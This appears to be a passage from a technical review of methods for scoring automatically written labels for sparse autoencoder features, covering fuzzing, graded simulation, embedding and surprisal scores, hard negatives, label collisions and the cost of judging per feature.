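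Some of the errors may have come from the test items rather than the judge. A feature for food doesn't necessarily fire on every word about food in a recipe. If a random mark lands on "leftovers" where the feature was zero, a judge that follows the label will accept the mark and be scored as wrong. This seldom happens with a feature tied to a single word, but it could happen often with one that responds to a topic.

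Paulo and colleagues later reported scores that show no such collapse. A judge must reject at least 52 per cent of the wrong items to reach their median of 0.76, even if it accepts every correct one. They used a newer judge, Llama 3.1 70b, but if they also moved the wrong marks to non-activating text, the task became much easier. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that judges have learned to locate the active token. Testing one judge on the same labels with both kinds of wrong mark would show how much of the improvement came from the easier items.

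### How far fuzzing resembles simulation

In simulation, most true activations are zero, so the task is mostly to find the few tokens where the feature is active. Paulo and colleagues argue that fuzzing tests nearly the same ability, and they found that fuzzing scores correlate with simulation scores more strongly than their other low-compute scores do.

In a simple case, the two scores are linked by a formula. Let the feature be either on or off, and let it be on for a share $p$ of the tokens. Using the label, the judge takes a share $a$ of the active tokens and a share $\varepsilon$ of the inactive ones to be active. With one mark per item, the fuzzing score is

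$$F=\frac{a+1-\varepsilon}{2}$$

If the same judge simulates the feature, it predicts activity on a share $m=pa+(1-p)\varepsilon$ of all tokens. The correlation between its predictions and the true activations is

$$r=(a-\varepsilon)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m(1-m)}}=(2F-1)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m(1-m)}}$$

If the judge predicts the correct number of active tokens, then $m=p$ and the square root is 1. A fuzzing score of 0.9 then corresponds to a simulation score of 0.8, and a chance-level fuzzing score of 0.5 corresponds to a simulation score of 0.

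Fuzzing and simulation scores diverge when the judge predicts activity on too many tokens. Suppose a feature is active on 2 per cent of tokens and the judge recognises 90 per cent of them. If the judge also wrongly predicts activity on 1 per cent of the inactive tokens, the fuzzing score is 0.945 and the simulation score is 0.76. If that error rate rises to 5 per cent, the fuzzing score falls only to 0.925, but the simulation score falls to 0.48. Inactive tokens are so numerous that, at the 5 per cent rate, the judge makes more false predictions of activity than true ones. Fuzzing uses a fixed number of wrong items for each feature, so the same false alarms have little effect on its score. A label that is slightly too broad can therefore score much better in fuzzing than in simulation.

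The formula also assumes that the judge treats a token the same way in simulation and fuzzing, which is doubtful. In simulation the judge has to search the whole text, while in fuzzing it only has to assess the few tokens in brackets. It can recognise a marked link without being able to predict which parts of a URL activate the feature. Fuzzing, like detection, also doesn't account for how strongly the feature fires.

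### Predicting the strength of an activation

Dugan and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania and Google DeepMind, brought strength back into the test in October 2026. They were building a classifier that detects AI-written text from the features of an autoencoder, so that a person could inspect the reasons for each decision. This works only if the labels are accurate, and they used a graded form of fuzzing to decide which features to keep:

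1. Find the feature's highest activation in each document. Sort the active documents into $k$ bins by this value, and put the inactive ones in bin 0.
2. Shorten each document to the text around its most active token. Put brackets around every token whose activation exceeds 10 per cent of the feature's overall maximum. In inactive documents, bracket a random token.
3. Show 10 documents, grouped by bin, to the explainer, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and ask for a label of at most 20 words.
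4. Give the same model the label and 50 documents in a single list, and ask it to predict the bin of each.
5. Compute the Spearman correlation between the predicted and true bins.

The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the values' ranks, with tied values sharing their average rank. A score of 1 means that the judge put the documents in the right order, and 0 means that its order has no overall relation to the true one. Dugan and colleagues call the result a simulation score, but it is not comparable with the older score of that name because the judge predicts one value per document rather than one per token.

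A label that reverses the order of strengths can pass a yes/no test and fail this one. Suppose the 50 documents are spread evenly over bins 0 to 4. A judge that separates active from inactive documents perfectly but reverses the order of the active ones gets a Spearman correlation of exactly 0. A judge that separates them perfectly but puts all the active documents in the same bin gets 0.71. With ten bins, the second judge would get 0.52, so scores from tests with different numbers of bins are not comparable.

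The figure of 0.71 matters because the main threshold for keeping a feature was 0.7. With five equal bins, a label could pass without any information about strength. Of about 65,000 features in four ready-made autoencoders, 34 per cent scored above 0.7 on a collection of peer reviews, and 9 per cent scored above a stricter threshold of 0.85. A label that doesn't describe strength can pass even the stricter threshold, as "Activates on the word 'potential'" did with a score of 0.88. The brackets may have helped the judge, since a weakly activating document can have them around another word, or have none if its activations are below the 10 per cent cut-off.

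There is some evidence that higher graded scores go with more useful labels. Dugan and colleagues gave a language model a feature's label and asked it to rewrite documents to remove only that feature. They compared how this changed the output of a classifier, trained to recognise reviews written by GPT-4o, with the effect of setting the feature to zero. Among 124 features that passed the 0.7 threshold, the rank correlation between the two effects was 0.78 for those that barely passed and 0.87 for those that scored above 0.75. These figures cover only one classifier and leave out features with poor labels.

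Even with graded scores, a label that leaves out the context can score well. In an informal check, Dugan and colleagues had language models turn some labels into search patterns and compared the matches with the features' real activations. About half of these labels were almost perfect. The rest were too broad to varying degrees, and the team suggests testing them on better-chosen hard negatives and on synthetic text.

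## Embedding scores: ranking contexts by similarity to the label

Detection and fuzzing require a language model to read every context and write an answer. Embedding scoring replaces that model with an encoder, which turns a whole text into a single vector, and measures how close each context's vector is to the label's. If the label is good, the contexts in which the feature fires should be the closest. This is the fastest of the tests because an encoder can be small and doesn't generate text.

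### Texts as vectors

Developers train encoders so that texts with related content get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and their lengths make no difference.

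People mainly use encoders for search, to find passages that answer a query. The page for NovaSearch's *stella en 400M v5*, an open encoder with about 400 million parameters, includes a demonstration with two queries and two passages. The encoder turns each text into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The matching pairs have similarities of 0.84 and 0.81, and the mismatched pairs have similarities of 0.30 and 0.33. Even unrelated texts can therefore have a similarity well above 0, so a single similarity means little without others to compare it with.

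NovaSearch supplies one prompt for retrieval and another for judging whether two sentences are similar. Comparing a label with contexts is closer to retrieval. A label such as "Words related to American football positions" describes what the contexts are examples of, so the two would rarely count as paraphrases. Paulo and colleagues therefore treat the label as a query and the contexts as documents to retrieve.

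### From similarities to a score

The test has four steps:

1. Embed a set of activating contexts and a set of random non-activating ones, with no tokens marked.
2. Put the label after the instruction "Retrieve sentences that could be related to the explanation" and embed the result.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between this vector and each context's vector.
4. Compute the AUROC, using the similarities as the ranking.

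Suppose three activating contexts have similarities of 0.62, 0.55 and 0.40, and three non-activating ones have 0.50, 0.31 and 0.22. Pairing each activating context with each non-activating one gives nine pairs. The contexts at 0.62 and 0.55 rank above all three of the non-activating ones, which gives six correct pairs. The context at 0.40 ranks above 0.31 and 0.22 but below 0.50, which gives two more. Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the embedding score is $8/9\approx0.89$.

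No cut-off sorts all six contexts correctly. The best ones, such as 0.35 or 0.52, give a balanced accuracy of 0.83. AUROC needs no cut-off, which helps because a cut-off that suits one label could be wrong for another. A vaguely worded label might have a similarity of about 0.3 with every context, while a specific label's similarities might range from 0.2 to 0.7.

One hundred contexts of each kind give 10,000 pairs, but the pairs are far from independent because each context appears in 100 of them. For a score near 0.68, the standard error from the choice of contexts is about 0.04.

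### The encoder and the scores it gives

Paulo and colleagues used a 400-million-parameter encoder from the Stella family because it was small and did well on MTEB, a standard benchmark for text embeddings. An encoder with 7 billion parameters gave similar scores, but they preferred the smaller one because it let them score more examples. They describe the approach as under-investigated, so this one comparison doesn't settle whether a better encoder would help.

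The median embedding score was between 0.67 and 0.69 in the main set-ups, against 0.51 for random labels. The two distributions overlap, with a quarter of real labels scoring 0.57 or less and a quarter of random labels scoring 0.57 or more. Detection separated real labels from random ones better, since three quarters of real labels scored at least 0.63 and three quarters of random labels scored at most 0.58.

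The gap between an embedding score of 0.68 and a detection score of 0.74 is also larger than it looks, because the embedding score is an AUROC and the detection score is a balanced accuracy. If the similarities of activating and non-activating contexts follow two normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.68 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of only about 0.63 at the best cut-off.

Embedding scores also favour different labels. The following table gives Paulo and colleagues' medians for labels from several sources.

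| Source of the labels | Embedding | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| People (100 features only) | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Explainer given the strongest activations | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Explainer given examples from every activation decile | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Explainer given a random sample of activations | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Explainer told to reason step by step | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Random labels | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Labels from the strongest activations did worse than the alternatives on detection but slightly better on embedding. The differences are small, but the reversal has a plausible explanation. These labels tend to be narrow, so a judge often rejects texts that activate the feature weakly, whereas an encoder can still score them as somewhat similar. A text about a buffet may be only loosely related to a label about buffers, but to rank well it only has to be closer to the label than random text is. Narrowness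 therefore lowers the embedding score less than the detection score, while vagueness may lower it more. The vague label for the food feature, for example, gives an encoder almost no subject to rank by.

### Topic, form and position

Similarity works best when the label names a subject. In the football example, the label shares its subject with the text about a tight end but not with the text about *The Lord of the Rings*, so the encoder can rank the two texts correctly from their subjects alone.

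Labels that describe form are harder to score with embeddings. One of Paulo and colleagues' labels, "A pronoun that signals the start of a quotation or dialogue", has a detection score of 0.90. The feature fires in a passage that begins "I spoke with her, and she had this awesome opportunity". A judge can check whether the passage contains such a pronoun. Although the passage fits the label, the two have little content in common, so an encoder is likely to place the passage near other texts about careers and training programmes, and the label near texts about grammar or writing.

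A label about a grammatical word, such as "the word 'the'", fits texts about tax, weather and football equally well, so similarity to the label is a poor basis for ranking them. Its embedding score would probably be close to 0.5 even if the feature fired on every "the" and nothing else. A low embedding score is therefore weak evidence against a label about grammar or punctuation. But some formal properties, such as being Python code or written in French, affect the whole text, and an encoder can probably detect them.

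Embedding also can't test whether a label names the right token, because each context has only one vector. If that vector were simply the average of 32 token vectors, the active token would contribute about 3 per cent of it. As in detection, the label "four-digit years" would score well even though its feature fires on "in". Paulo and colleagues' median scores fell from 0.70 with 16-token contexts to 0.67 with 32 and 0.65 with 64. The active token's smaller share of the vector would explain the fall if the scored contexts grew along with those given to the explainer, but the paper is unclear on whether they did.

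### Negation

Some labels have to exclude something, such as "the word 'bank', except in finance", and encoders handle this badly. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) illustrates the problem with a news headline about a polar bear study and obesity, a close paraphrase of it, and its negation. Most general-purpose encoders failed to place the paraphrase much closer to the original than the negation was. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes this weakness to encoders learning to represent words by the contexts in which they occur, since a statement and its denial occur in much the same contexts. The paper proposes further training on examples from a large language model.

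Work on audio and images suggests that making an encoder larger isn't enough to make it handle negation. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) tests encoders that match text with audio. In the larger one, WAVE-7B, negating a concept changed the text's vector only 12 per cent as much as replacing the concept with another. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) attributes part of the problem to how vectors are compared. In an encoder that matches text with images, adding "not" moved the text's vector by 31 per cent of its length in a fairly consistent direction, but this had almost no effect on how well the text matched images with or without the concept.

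If text encoders behave the same way, the embedding of the label about banks would be close to those of the financial texts it excludes. This would seldom lower the label's embedding score, because random text rarely mentions banks. The fault would appear only with hard negatives, here financial texts about banks.

### Examples in place of the label

Paulo and Belrose developed a version of the test with no label, called example embedding scoring, to find out whether a feature's activating contexts resemble one another. It uses two sets of $N$ contexts, $E^+$ from one activation decile and $E^-$ from non-activating text, plus a further context of each kind as a query. For the activating query $q$, the measure is how much closer it is, on average, to its own set than to the other:

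$$\Delta_+=\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{e\in E^+}\cos(q,e)-\sum_{e\in E^-}\cos(q,e)\right)$$

The non-activating query gets the corresponding value $\Delta_-$, and the AUROC comes from these values over many choices of sets and queries.

The results were poor on features from SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. The AUROCs were fairly close to 0.5, even when the test compared activation deciles that were far apart. Only the top decile stood out, with values between 0.64 and 0.70. Paulo and Belrose suggest that the active tokens carry much of the information about how strongly a feature fires, while the surrounding text is similar at all strengths. Bracketing the active tokens probably doesn't help, because an ordinary encoder hasn't been trained on what the brackets mean.

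This version has no label, so bad labels can't be the cause of its low scores, but the encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, might be. It has 22 million parameters, far fewer than the Stella model, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that it makes the features look less interpretable than they are. They still consider the method promising because it is fast.

Little other work has used or improved embedding scores, and no published study seems to have repeated the original test with a newer encoder. Karvonen and colleagues chose a judge for SAEBench instead. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured the reliability of simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity scores, but used an encoder, E5-small-v2, only to compare labels. The similarity between a feature's labels stayed high even when its scores changed substantially. This could mean that differences in wording that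 change a judge's scores barely change a label's vector, in which case embedding scores would be a poor way to choose between two similar labels. But the feature's scores may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the labels.

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests labels for neurons in vision models by ranking images without an encoder. It generates images from a neuron's label, runs them through the network together with ordinary control images, and ranks all of them by how strongly the neuron responds. The score is again an AUROC. For output neurons of the image classifier ResNet18, whose correct labels are known, correct labels averaged 0.98 and random ones 0.47. Because the ranking depends on the neuron's response, a match in topic is not enough for a high score. But the test can't reveal that the neuron also responds to things the label leaves out, because the positive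 images are generated from the label. Embedding scores can reveal this because their positive items come from the feature's real activations.

### Surprisal: does the label make the text more probable?

Paulo and colleagues tried one other ranking test, surprisal scoring. It uses a base model, a language model that has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. A good label should make activating contexts more probable to this model, much as knowing that an article is about football makes its next words easier to guess. For a context $x$ and a label $z$, the measure is

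$$\log p(x\mid z)-\log p(x\mid \tilde z)$$

where $\tilde z$ is a fixed placeholder, "Various unrelated sentences." The score is the AUROC when these differences rank the contexts.

Suppose an activating context has a log-probability of −80 with the label and −86 with the placeholder. The label makes the context more probable, so it scores 6. A non-activating context with log-probabilities of −95 and −94 scores −1, so the activating context correctly ranks higher. Subtracting the placeholder's value corrects for some texts being harder to predict than others regardless of the label. Without this subtraction, an irrelevant text that is easy to predict could outrank a hard-to-predict activating one.

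The prompt to the base model, Llama 3.1 70b, includes several descriptions with matching sentences before the label under test. Some describe topics, such as banking, and others describe form, such as four-digit years or "The" at the start of a sentence. In principle, surprisal scoring can give a high score to a label that an encoder can't use, because a base model given a label about years can assign more probability to digits.

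In practice the gain in log-probability may be too small to detect. The log-probability of a context is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and a label about years mainly helps predict the year. If the label raises the probability of that token from 0.02 to 0.10, the sum rises by $\ln 5\approx1.6$, which small changes at the other 31 tokens can outweigh. A label that names a topic can make many tokens slightly more probable. This may be why surprisal scores follow embedding scores more closely than they follow the scores of any other test, although the two methods have little in common.

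Surprisal is also slower to compute than a score from a small encoder, because the 70-billion-parameter model has to process each context twice, once with the label and once with the placeholder. Paulo and colleagues left surprisal out when they compared ways of writing labels. They used fuzzing, detection and embedding scores, which they considered quick to compute and easy to interpret.

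## How the choice of non-activating contexts sets the score

Detection, fuzzing and embedding scores all depend on both text in which the feature fires and text in which it doesn't. The feature determines which contexts are activating, but researchers choose which non-activating ones to include, and most sample them at random from ordinary text. That choice can change a label's score from nearly perfect to chance, even with the same judge.

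### Testing the label "the word stop"

Consider again the feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", and the label "the word stop", which is too broad. Suppose that one token in ten thousand is a "stop" on which the feature stays silent. A judge that takes the label literally accepts every activating context and rejects 99.7 per cent of random 32-token windows, so its balanced accuracy is

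$$\frac{1+0.997}{2}\approx0.998$$

Now replace the random windows with hard negatives that contain "stop" in other phrases, such as "the bus stop". The judge still accepts every activating context, but it accepts all the hard negatives too:

$$\frac{1+0}{2}=0.5$$

If a share $h$ of the non-activating contexts contains the word, the score is about $1-h/2$. Whoever builds the test can therefore get any score from 0.5 to nearly 1 by changing $h$.

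The choice can also reverse the order of two labels. Suppose that 60 per cent of the feature's activations follow "don't" and the rest follow "won't". The label "stop after don't" is then too narrow, and a literal judge gives these scores:

| Label | Random text | Text with "stop" in other phrases |
|---|---|---|
| "stop after don't or won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "the word stop" | 0.998 | 0.50 |
| "stop after don't" | 0.80 | 0.80 |

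On random text, the broad label scores almost as high as the correct one and far higher than the narrow one. In about 73 per cent of tests with 100 random windows, no window contains a "stop" that doesn't activate the feature, so the broad and correct labels get identical scores. Adding more random windows reduces the noise but leaves the broad label's expected score at 0.998. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the random contexts in their own test can't show whether a feature fires on a token in general or only in a particular context.

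### Base rates and precision

A judge with high balanced accuracy can also have very low precision, because most features are so rare. If a feature fires in 0.1 per cent of contexts, 100,000 ordinary contexts contain 100 activating ones and 99,900 non-activating ones. A judge that classifies 90 per cent of each group correctly accepts 90 contexts rightly and 9,990 wrongly, a precision of about 0.9 per cent. The next table shows how precision changes if the judge gets better at rejecting non-activating contexts while still accepting 90 per cent of the activating ones.

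| Non-activating contexts rejected | Balanced accuracy | Precision in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.900 | 0.9% |
| 99% | 0.945 | 8% |
| 99.9% | 0.950 | 47% |
| 99.99% | 0.950 | 90% |

Between the last two rows, precision nearly doubles but balanced accuracy doesn't visibly change. A test with 100 random contexts couldn't distinguish the two cases, because the judge would most likely label all 100 correctly in both.

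*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) examines the same problem by comparing a correct label with one that misses half of the inputs that activate a neuron and one that covers extra inputs. For most measures, the ability to tell these labels apart depends greatly on whether the data is balanced. Balanced accuracy on ordinary text treats the two faults very unequally. If a feature fires in a share $\gamma$ of contexts, a label that covers only half of them scores 0.75 however rare the feature is. A label that covers all of them plus an equal number of others scores

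$$1-\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

A label that fits every context that activates a feature, plus an equal number that don't, has a balanced accuracy of 0.83 if the feature fires in a quarter of contexts, but 0.9995 if it fires in a thousandth. Testing on equal numbers of activating and random contexts doesn't help, because a broad label for a rare feature still wrongly matches few of the random ones. Selecting labels by this score therefore gives little reason to reject a broad one. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* reports that automatically written labels tend to be too broad, and proposes testing them on sentences similar to the activating ones.

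### Finding hard negatives

Researchers have looked for hard negatives in three main ways, and each can miss cases that another would find.

EleutherAI and others use the decoder directions to choose non-activating contexts. A larger autoencoder often splits a broad feature into several more specific ones, whose directions $d_i$ tend to be similar. The contexts that activate one of these features are natural counterexamples for the labels of the others. In a variant of detection called neighbour scoring, EleutherAI found the ten features with the highest cosine similarity to the tested feature and used their top ten activating contexts as the non-activating items.

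Another method is to choose non-activating contexts that are similar to the activating ones. Delphi, EleutherAI's software library for labelling and scoring features, has a setting that does this with FAISS, a tool for fast similarity search. According to its documentation, delphi embeds both kinds of context with an encoder, builds an index, and looks up the non-activating contexts closest to the activating ones. The example in the documentation uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the small encoder that Paulo and Belrose suspected of making features look less interpretable.

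The same setting also changes how delphi writes labels. It automatically switches to an explainer that is given both non-activating and activating contexts (up to 5 and 15, respectively, in the documentation's example), so that it can avoid labels that cover both. Turning the setting on therefore makes the test harder and may also improve the labels. If the labels do improve, the change in score understates how much harder the test has become. To isolate the effect of the non-activating contexts, researchers would have to score the same labels with both kinds of non-activating context.

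The remaining method finds features that fire on overlapping sets of texts. The usual measure is the Jaccard similarity, the number of texts on which both features fire divided by the number on which at least one does. A hard negative is a text on which the similar feature fires and the feature under test doesn't.

These methods would give different results for the "stop" feature. Suppose the autoencoder has a second feature for all other uses of "stop". The two features would seldom fire in the same short context, so their Jaccard similarity would be close to zero and the overlap method would miss the pair. Their decoder directions might well be similar, in which case neighbour scoring would find the second feature. An encoder would return texts on related subjects, whether or not they contained the word. The most direct method for this label is to search for "stop" in text where the first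 feature doesn't fire. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes a technique by Gao and colleagues that could automate this search. They fitted short word patterns with wildcards to a feature's activating text and used the patterns to pick test inputs from a dataset.

### How far scores fall

In EleutherAI's trial of neighbour scoring, which takes non-activating contexts from similar features, balanced accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to roughly chance. It rose again as the team used less similar features. The labels evidently described something that the closest features had in common. However, EleutherAI hadn't removed contexts in which the tested feature also fired, so some contexts were wrongly counted as non-activating.

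Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a larger comparison on autoencoders for eight language models. They sampled 100 active features from each autoencoder. They tested each feature's label on up to 50 activating contexts, spread over four levels of activation strength, and 50 random contexts in which the feature was inactive. They also used up to 50 hard negatives, which were contexts in which the labeled feature was inactive but a feature with a similar decoder direction fired. Each context ended at a target token and included up to 32 tokens before it.

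Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct each wrote labels and judged the other's. The judge predicted whether the feature would fire in each context, and Delisle and Tan ranked the contexts by the odds the judge gave to "Yes" over "No". The score is therefore a detection AUROC. The table gives the averages for the randomly sampled features.

| Model under study | Mistral judging, random | Mistral judging, hard | Qwen judging, random | Qwen judging, hard |
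|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.723 | 0.641 | 0.704 | 0.638 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 | 0.734 | 0.665 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.791 | 0.713 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.670 | 0.764 | 0.673 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.708 | 0.786 | 0.705 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |
| Average | 0.792 | 0.677 | 0.757 | 0.679 |

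Scores fell for every model with both judges, by 0.04 to 0.16. On average, the labels lost 39 per cent of their margin over chance with Mistral as judge and 30 per cent with Qwen. These drops are much smaller than the collapse in EleutherAI's trial. Most labels evidently contain some information that distinguishes a feature from its neighbours, though less than the scores on random text suggest.

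Hard negatives also shrank the differences between models. With random negatives, Gemma-2-9B's features seem clearly easier to describe than GPT-2's, scoring 0.08 higher with Mistral as judge and 0.06 higher with Qwen. With hard negatives, the difference is at most 0.003 either way. Gemma's labels may describe the general subject better without capturing fine distinctions any better. However, each autoencoder supplies its own hard negatives, and Gemma's may be harder, so these figures don't establish that the two sets of labels are equally good.

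Hard negatives also weaken one of Delisle and Tan's results. They mainly propose training autoencoders after removing the direction that accounts for most of the variation in a model's activity. In the five models where this direction caused the most problems, they tested the 100 features whose removal most damaged the model's predictions. With random negatives, the new autoencoders raised the average AUROC for such features by 0.20 with Mistral as judge and 0.08 with Qwen. With hard negatives, the gains were 0.14 and 0.02. The paper gives confidence intervals only for random negatives, so the 0.02 gain could be noise.

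Hard negatives are not always harder for the judge than random ones. In the standard autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, with Qwen judging, the average score for the 100 most important features was 0.586 with random negatives and 0.625 with hard ones. This was the only rise among the 64 comparisons that the paper's results allow, and the labels there were already poor.

### One label for many features

Neighbouring features can be so alike that they get the same label. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted how often this happens in a public collection of 722 features that experts had labelled by hand, taken from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The collection has only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1 per cent of the features share theirs with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", belongs to 101 features, and another 36 are labelled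 "plural animate nouns".

McCann also expresses the overlap in bits. Identifying one of 722 features takes $\log_2 722\approx9.5$ bits. The labels supply 6.65 bits on average, and the remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven features. Some of the missing information was in the experts' notes. According to these notes, one feature labelled "plural nouns" fires in algebra contexts, and another with the same label fires in scientific contexts.

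The 82.1 per cent figure probably overstates the problem for detection tests. The 101 "plural nouns" features come from 18 layers, while a detection test covers one autoencoder at one layer, where fewer features would share the label. The experts also labelled many features from the same conceptual region, as McCann acknowledges for Gemma. McCann expects machine-written labels to repeat at least as often but didn't measure them. The hand-written labels average three words, while the machine-written ones that Paulo and colleagues publish are often much longer, so exact repeats are likely to be rarer among machine-written labels, though two differently worded labels can still fail to distinguish their features.

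McCann proves that two features with the same label and the same pattern of firing on the test texts must get the same detection score, which is true almost by definition. Random text seldom includes the places where one feature fires and its neighbour doesn't, so the label "plural nouns" could score 0.95 for dozens of features.

McCann's proposed remedy, the discrimination score, concentrates on those places:

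1. Record which texts in a reference collection activate each feature.
2. For the feature under test, $f$, find the $k$ features with the highest Jaccard similarity to it.
3. For each of these neighbours, $g$, draw $m$ pairs of texts. In each pair, $t^+$ activates $f$ but not $g$, and $t^-$ activates $g$ but not $f$.
4. Give the judge the label of $f$ and ask for the probability that $f$ fires on each text.
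5. Compute the share of pairs in which $t^+$ gets the higher probability, and average over the neighbours.

Suppose $f$ fires on plural nouns in algebra and $g$ on plural nouns in chemistry. The label "plural nouns" fits both texts equally well, so its score should be about 0.5, while "plural nouns in algebra" should score close to 1. However, the published formula gives no credit for ties, so "plural nouns" would score 0 if the judge assigned both texts exactly the same probability. Counting ties as half, as AUROC does, would fix this.

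McCann suggests $k=8$ and $m=4$, which gives 32 pairs and 64 texts to judge. If the pairs were independent, the standard error near 0.5 would be about 0.09, so a single feature's score would be imprecise. McCann has not yet tried the method with a judge. McCann also proposes a correction that takes less compute, which is to divide the detection score by the number of features with the same label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would become 0.009. This seems too crude to be useful, because rewording one feature's label to "nouns in the plural" would restore that feature's full score without making the label more informative.

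### When a hard negative fits the label

A reasonable objection to all these tests is that similar features often activate together, so a context taken from a neighbouring feature may activate the tested feature too. A judge that correctly accepts that context then gets a lower score.

The effect of such errors is easy to estimate. Let $B$ be the balanced accuracy on correctly classified contexts, and let a share $c$ of the supposed negatives really activate the feature. If the judge accepts these as often as it accepts other activating contexts, the measured score is

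$$0.5+(1-c)(B-0.5)$$

With $B=0.8$, the score would be 0.65 if half of the negatives were wrongly classified, and would fall to 0.5 only if all of them were. Co-firing alone therefore can't explain EleutherAI's fall to chance unless almost all of the neighbours' contexts also activated the tested feature. More likely, the labels also failed on many genuine negatives.

Checking the feature's recorded activations removes most of these errors. Delisle and Tan used only inactive contexts, but if "inactive" describes only the target token, the feature could still have fired earlier in the same text. The discrimination score excludes every text on which both features fire, which leaves little text to test when the features are very similar. At a Jaccard similarity of 0.8, the score covers only a fifth of the texts on which either feature fires, and those texts may not be typical of either feature.

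A context can fit a feature's label even when the feature is certainly inactive on it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* describes a pattern called feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" does not activate when a more specific one such as "algebra" does. Training pushes the autoencoder to use few features at a time, and the specific feature can represent both concepts. A text about algebra is then a hard negative for the "math" feature, and a judge that accepts it mispredicts the activation even though the text is about math.

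Whether this counts against the label depends on what the label is for. Someone who uses the "math" feature to detect mathematical text needs to know that it misses algebra, so the lower score is a useful warning. But "math" is a good label for someone who wants to know what the feature represents, and the missed algebra is a flaw in the autoencoder. An explainer could raise the score by writing "mathematics except algebra", but for an autoencoder with many absorbed features, such labels would become long lists of exceptions.

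Hard negatives also can't show how often a label is wrong in ordinary text. The label "the word stop" scores 0.5 whether the feature fires on nine occurrences in ten or one in a thousand, because the negatives include only occurrences where it doesn't fire. A more direct way to measure precision is to collect text that fits the label and see how much of it activates the feature. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* notes that earlier researchers have done this by searching datasets for matching passages and by having a model write new ones. If the feature fires on one "stop" in ten, a search for the word would show a precision of about 10 per cent.

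EleutherAI tried generation scoring, the version with newly written text, on 300 labels for GPT-2 features. A language model wrote ten examples for each label, and for a significant fraction of the labels the examples didn't activate the feature. Either the labels or the model that wrote the examples could have been the cause. A label that is too broad can also get a perfect score by luck. If a feature activates only on "don't stop" but its label is "the word stop", the model might happen to write only sentences with "don't stop".

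## Cost per feature and the number of features each test can cover

Hard negatives and samples from every activation decile are useful only if researchers can afford enough judgements. The cost of scoring a feature depends on how many tokens the judge reads and writes and what the provider charges for them.

### Token counts and 2024 prices

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring one label on 100 contexts. The last column of the table multiplies their figures for 100,000 features by ten.

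| Test | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Cost per 100,000 features | Cost per million features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | about 4,000 | none | about \$50 | about \$500 |
| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | \$588 | \$5,880 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | \$676 | \$6,760 |
| Simulation, one pass | 104,900 | 5 | \$3,600 | \$36,000 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | \$18,700 | \$187,000 |

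The embedding figure assumes a price of \$0.13 per million tokens, and the others assume Llama 70b as the judge. In one-pass simulation, a program reads the judge's probabilities at every token of the context at once, while in token-by-token simulation the judge writes out its predictions. Detection costs about 1/6 as much as one-pass simulation and 1/32 as much as token-by-token simulation. The standard test in the same paper uses 200 contexts, so a full detection score costs twice the amount in the table, or about \$11,800 per million features.

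EleutherAI's July 2024 post gives a far lower cost for detection or fuzzing, \$125 per million features, but this covers only one prompt per feature, with five contexts and GPT-4o mini as the judge. Testing 100 contexts would take twenty such prompts and cost \$2,500 per million features. Most of the remaining gap comes from the price of the judge, which works out to about \$0.34 per million input tokens for Llama 70b in the paper and about \$0.15 for GPT-4o mini in the post.

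The post may also have undercounted tokens. It lists 53 tokens per prompt that other prompts don't share, or about ten for each of the five contexts, but the paper's counts imply 51 to 54 per context. If the post counted only one context, the \$125 should have been about \$155. The post's headline comparison, \$1,300 to interpret 1.5 million GPT-2 features against roughly \$200,000 with earlier methods, appears to use the same five-context test.

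Writing a label costs less than testing it on 100 contexts. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing labels at \$200 per million features. This seems too low, because the forty windows given to the explainer for each feature contain 1,280 tokens, which alone would cost \$435 per million features at the price they used for judging. Writing would still cost less than testing if the true figure were several times their estimate.

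### The same tests at 2026 prices

Llama 3.3 70B is the closest current equivalent of the judge in these estimates. AnotherWrapper's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct Pricing* (2026) lists its price as \$0.20 per million tokens for both input and output in September 2026. CloudPrice, a price comparison site, lists the same price from Crusoe and \$0.72 on Amazon Bedrock. The next table applies these two prices to the paper's token counts.

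| Test, 100 contexts | Per million features, 2024 | At \$0.20 per million tokens | At \$0.72 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | \$5,880 | \$3,450 | \$12,400 |
| Fuzzing | \$6,760 | \$3,970 | \$14,300 |
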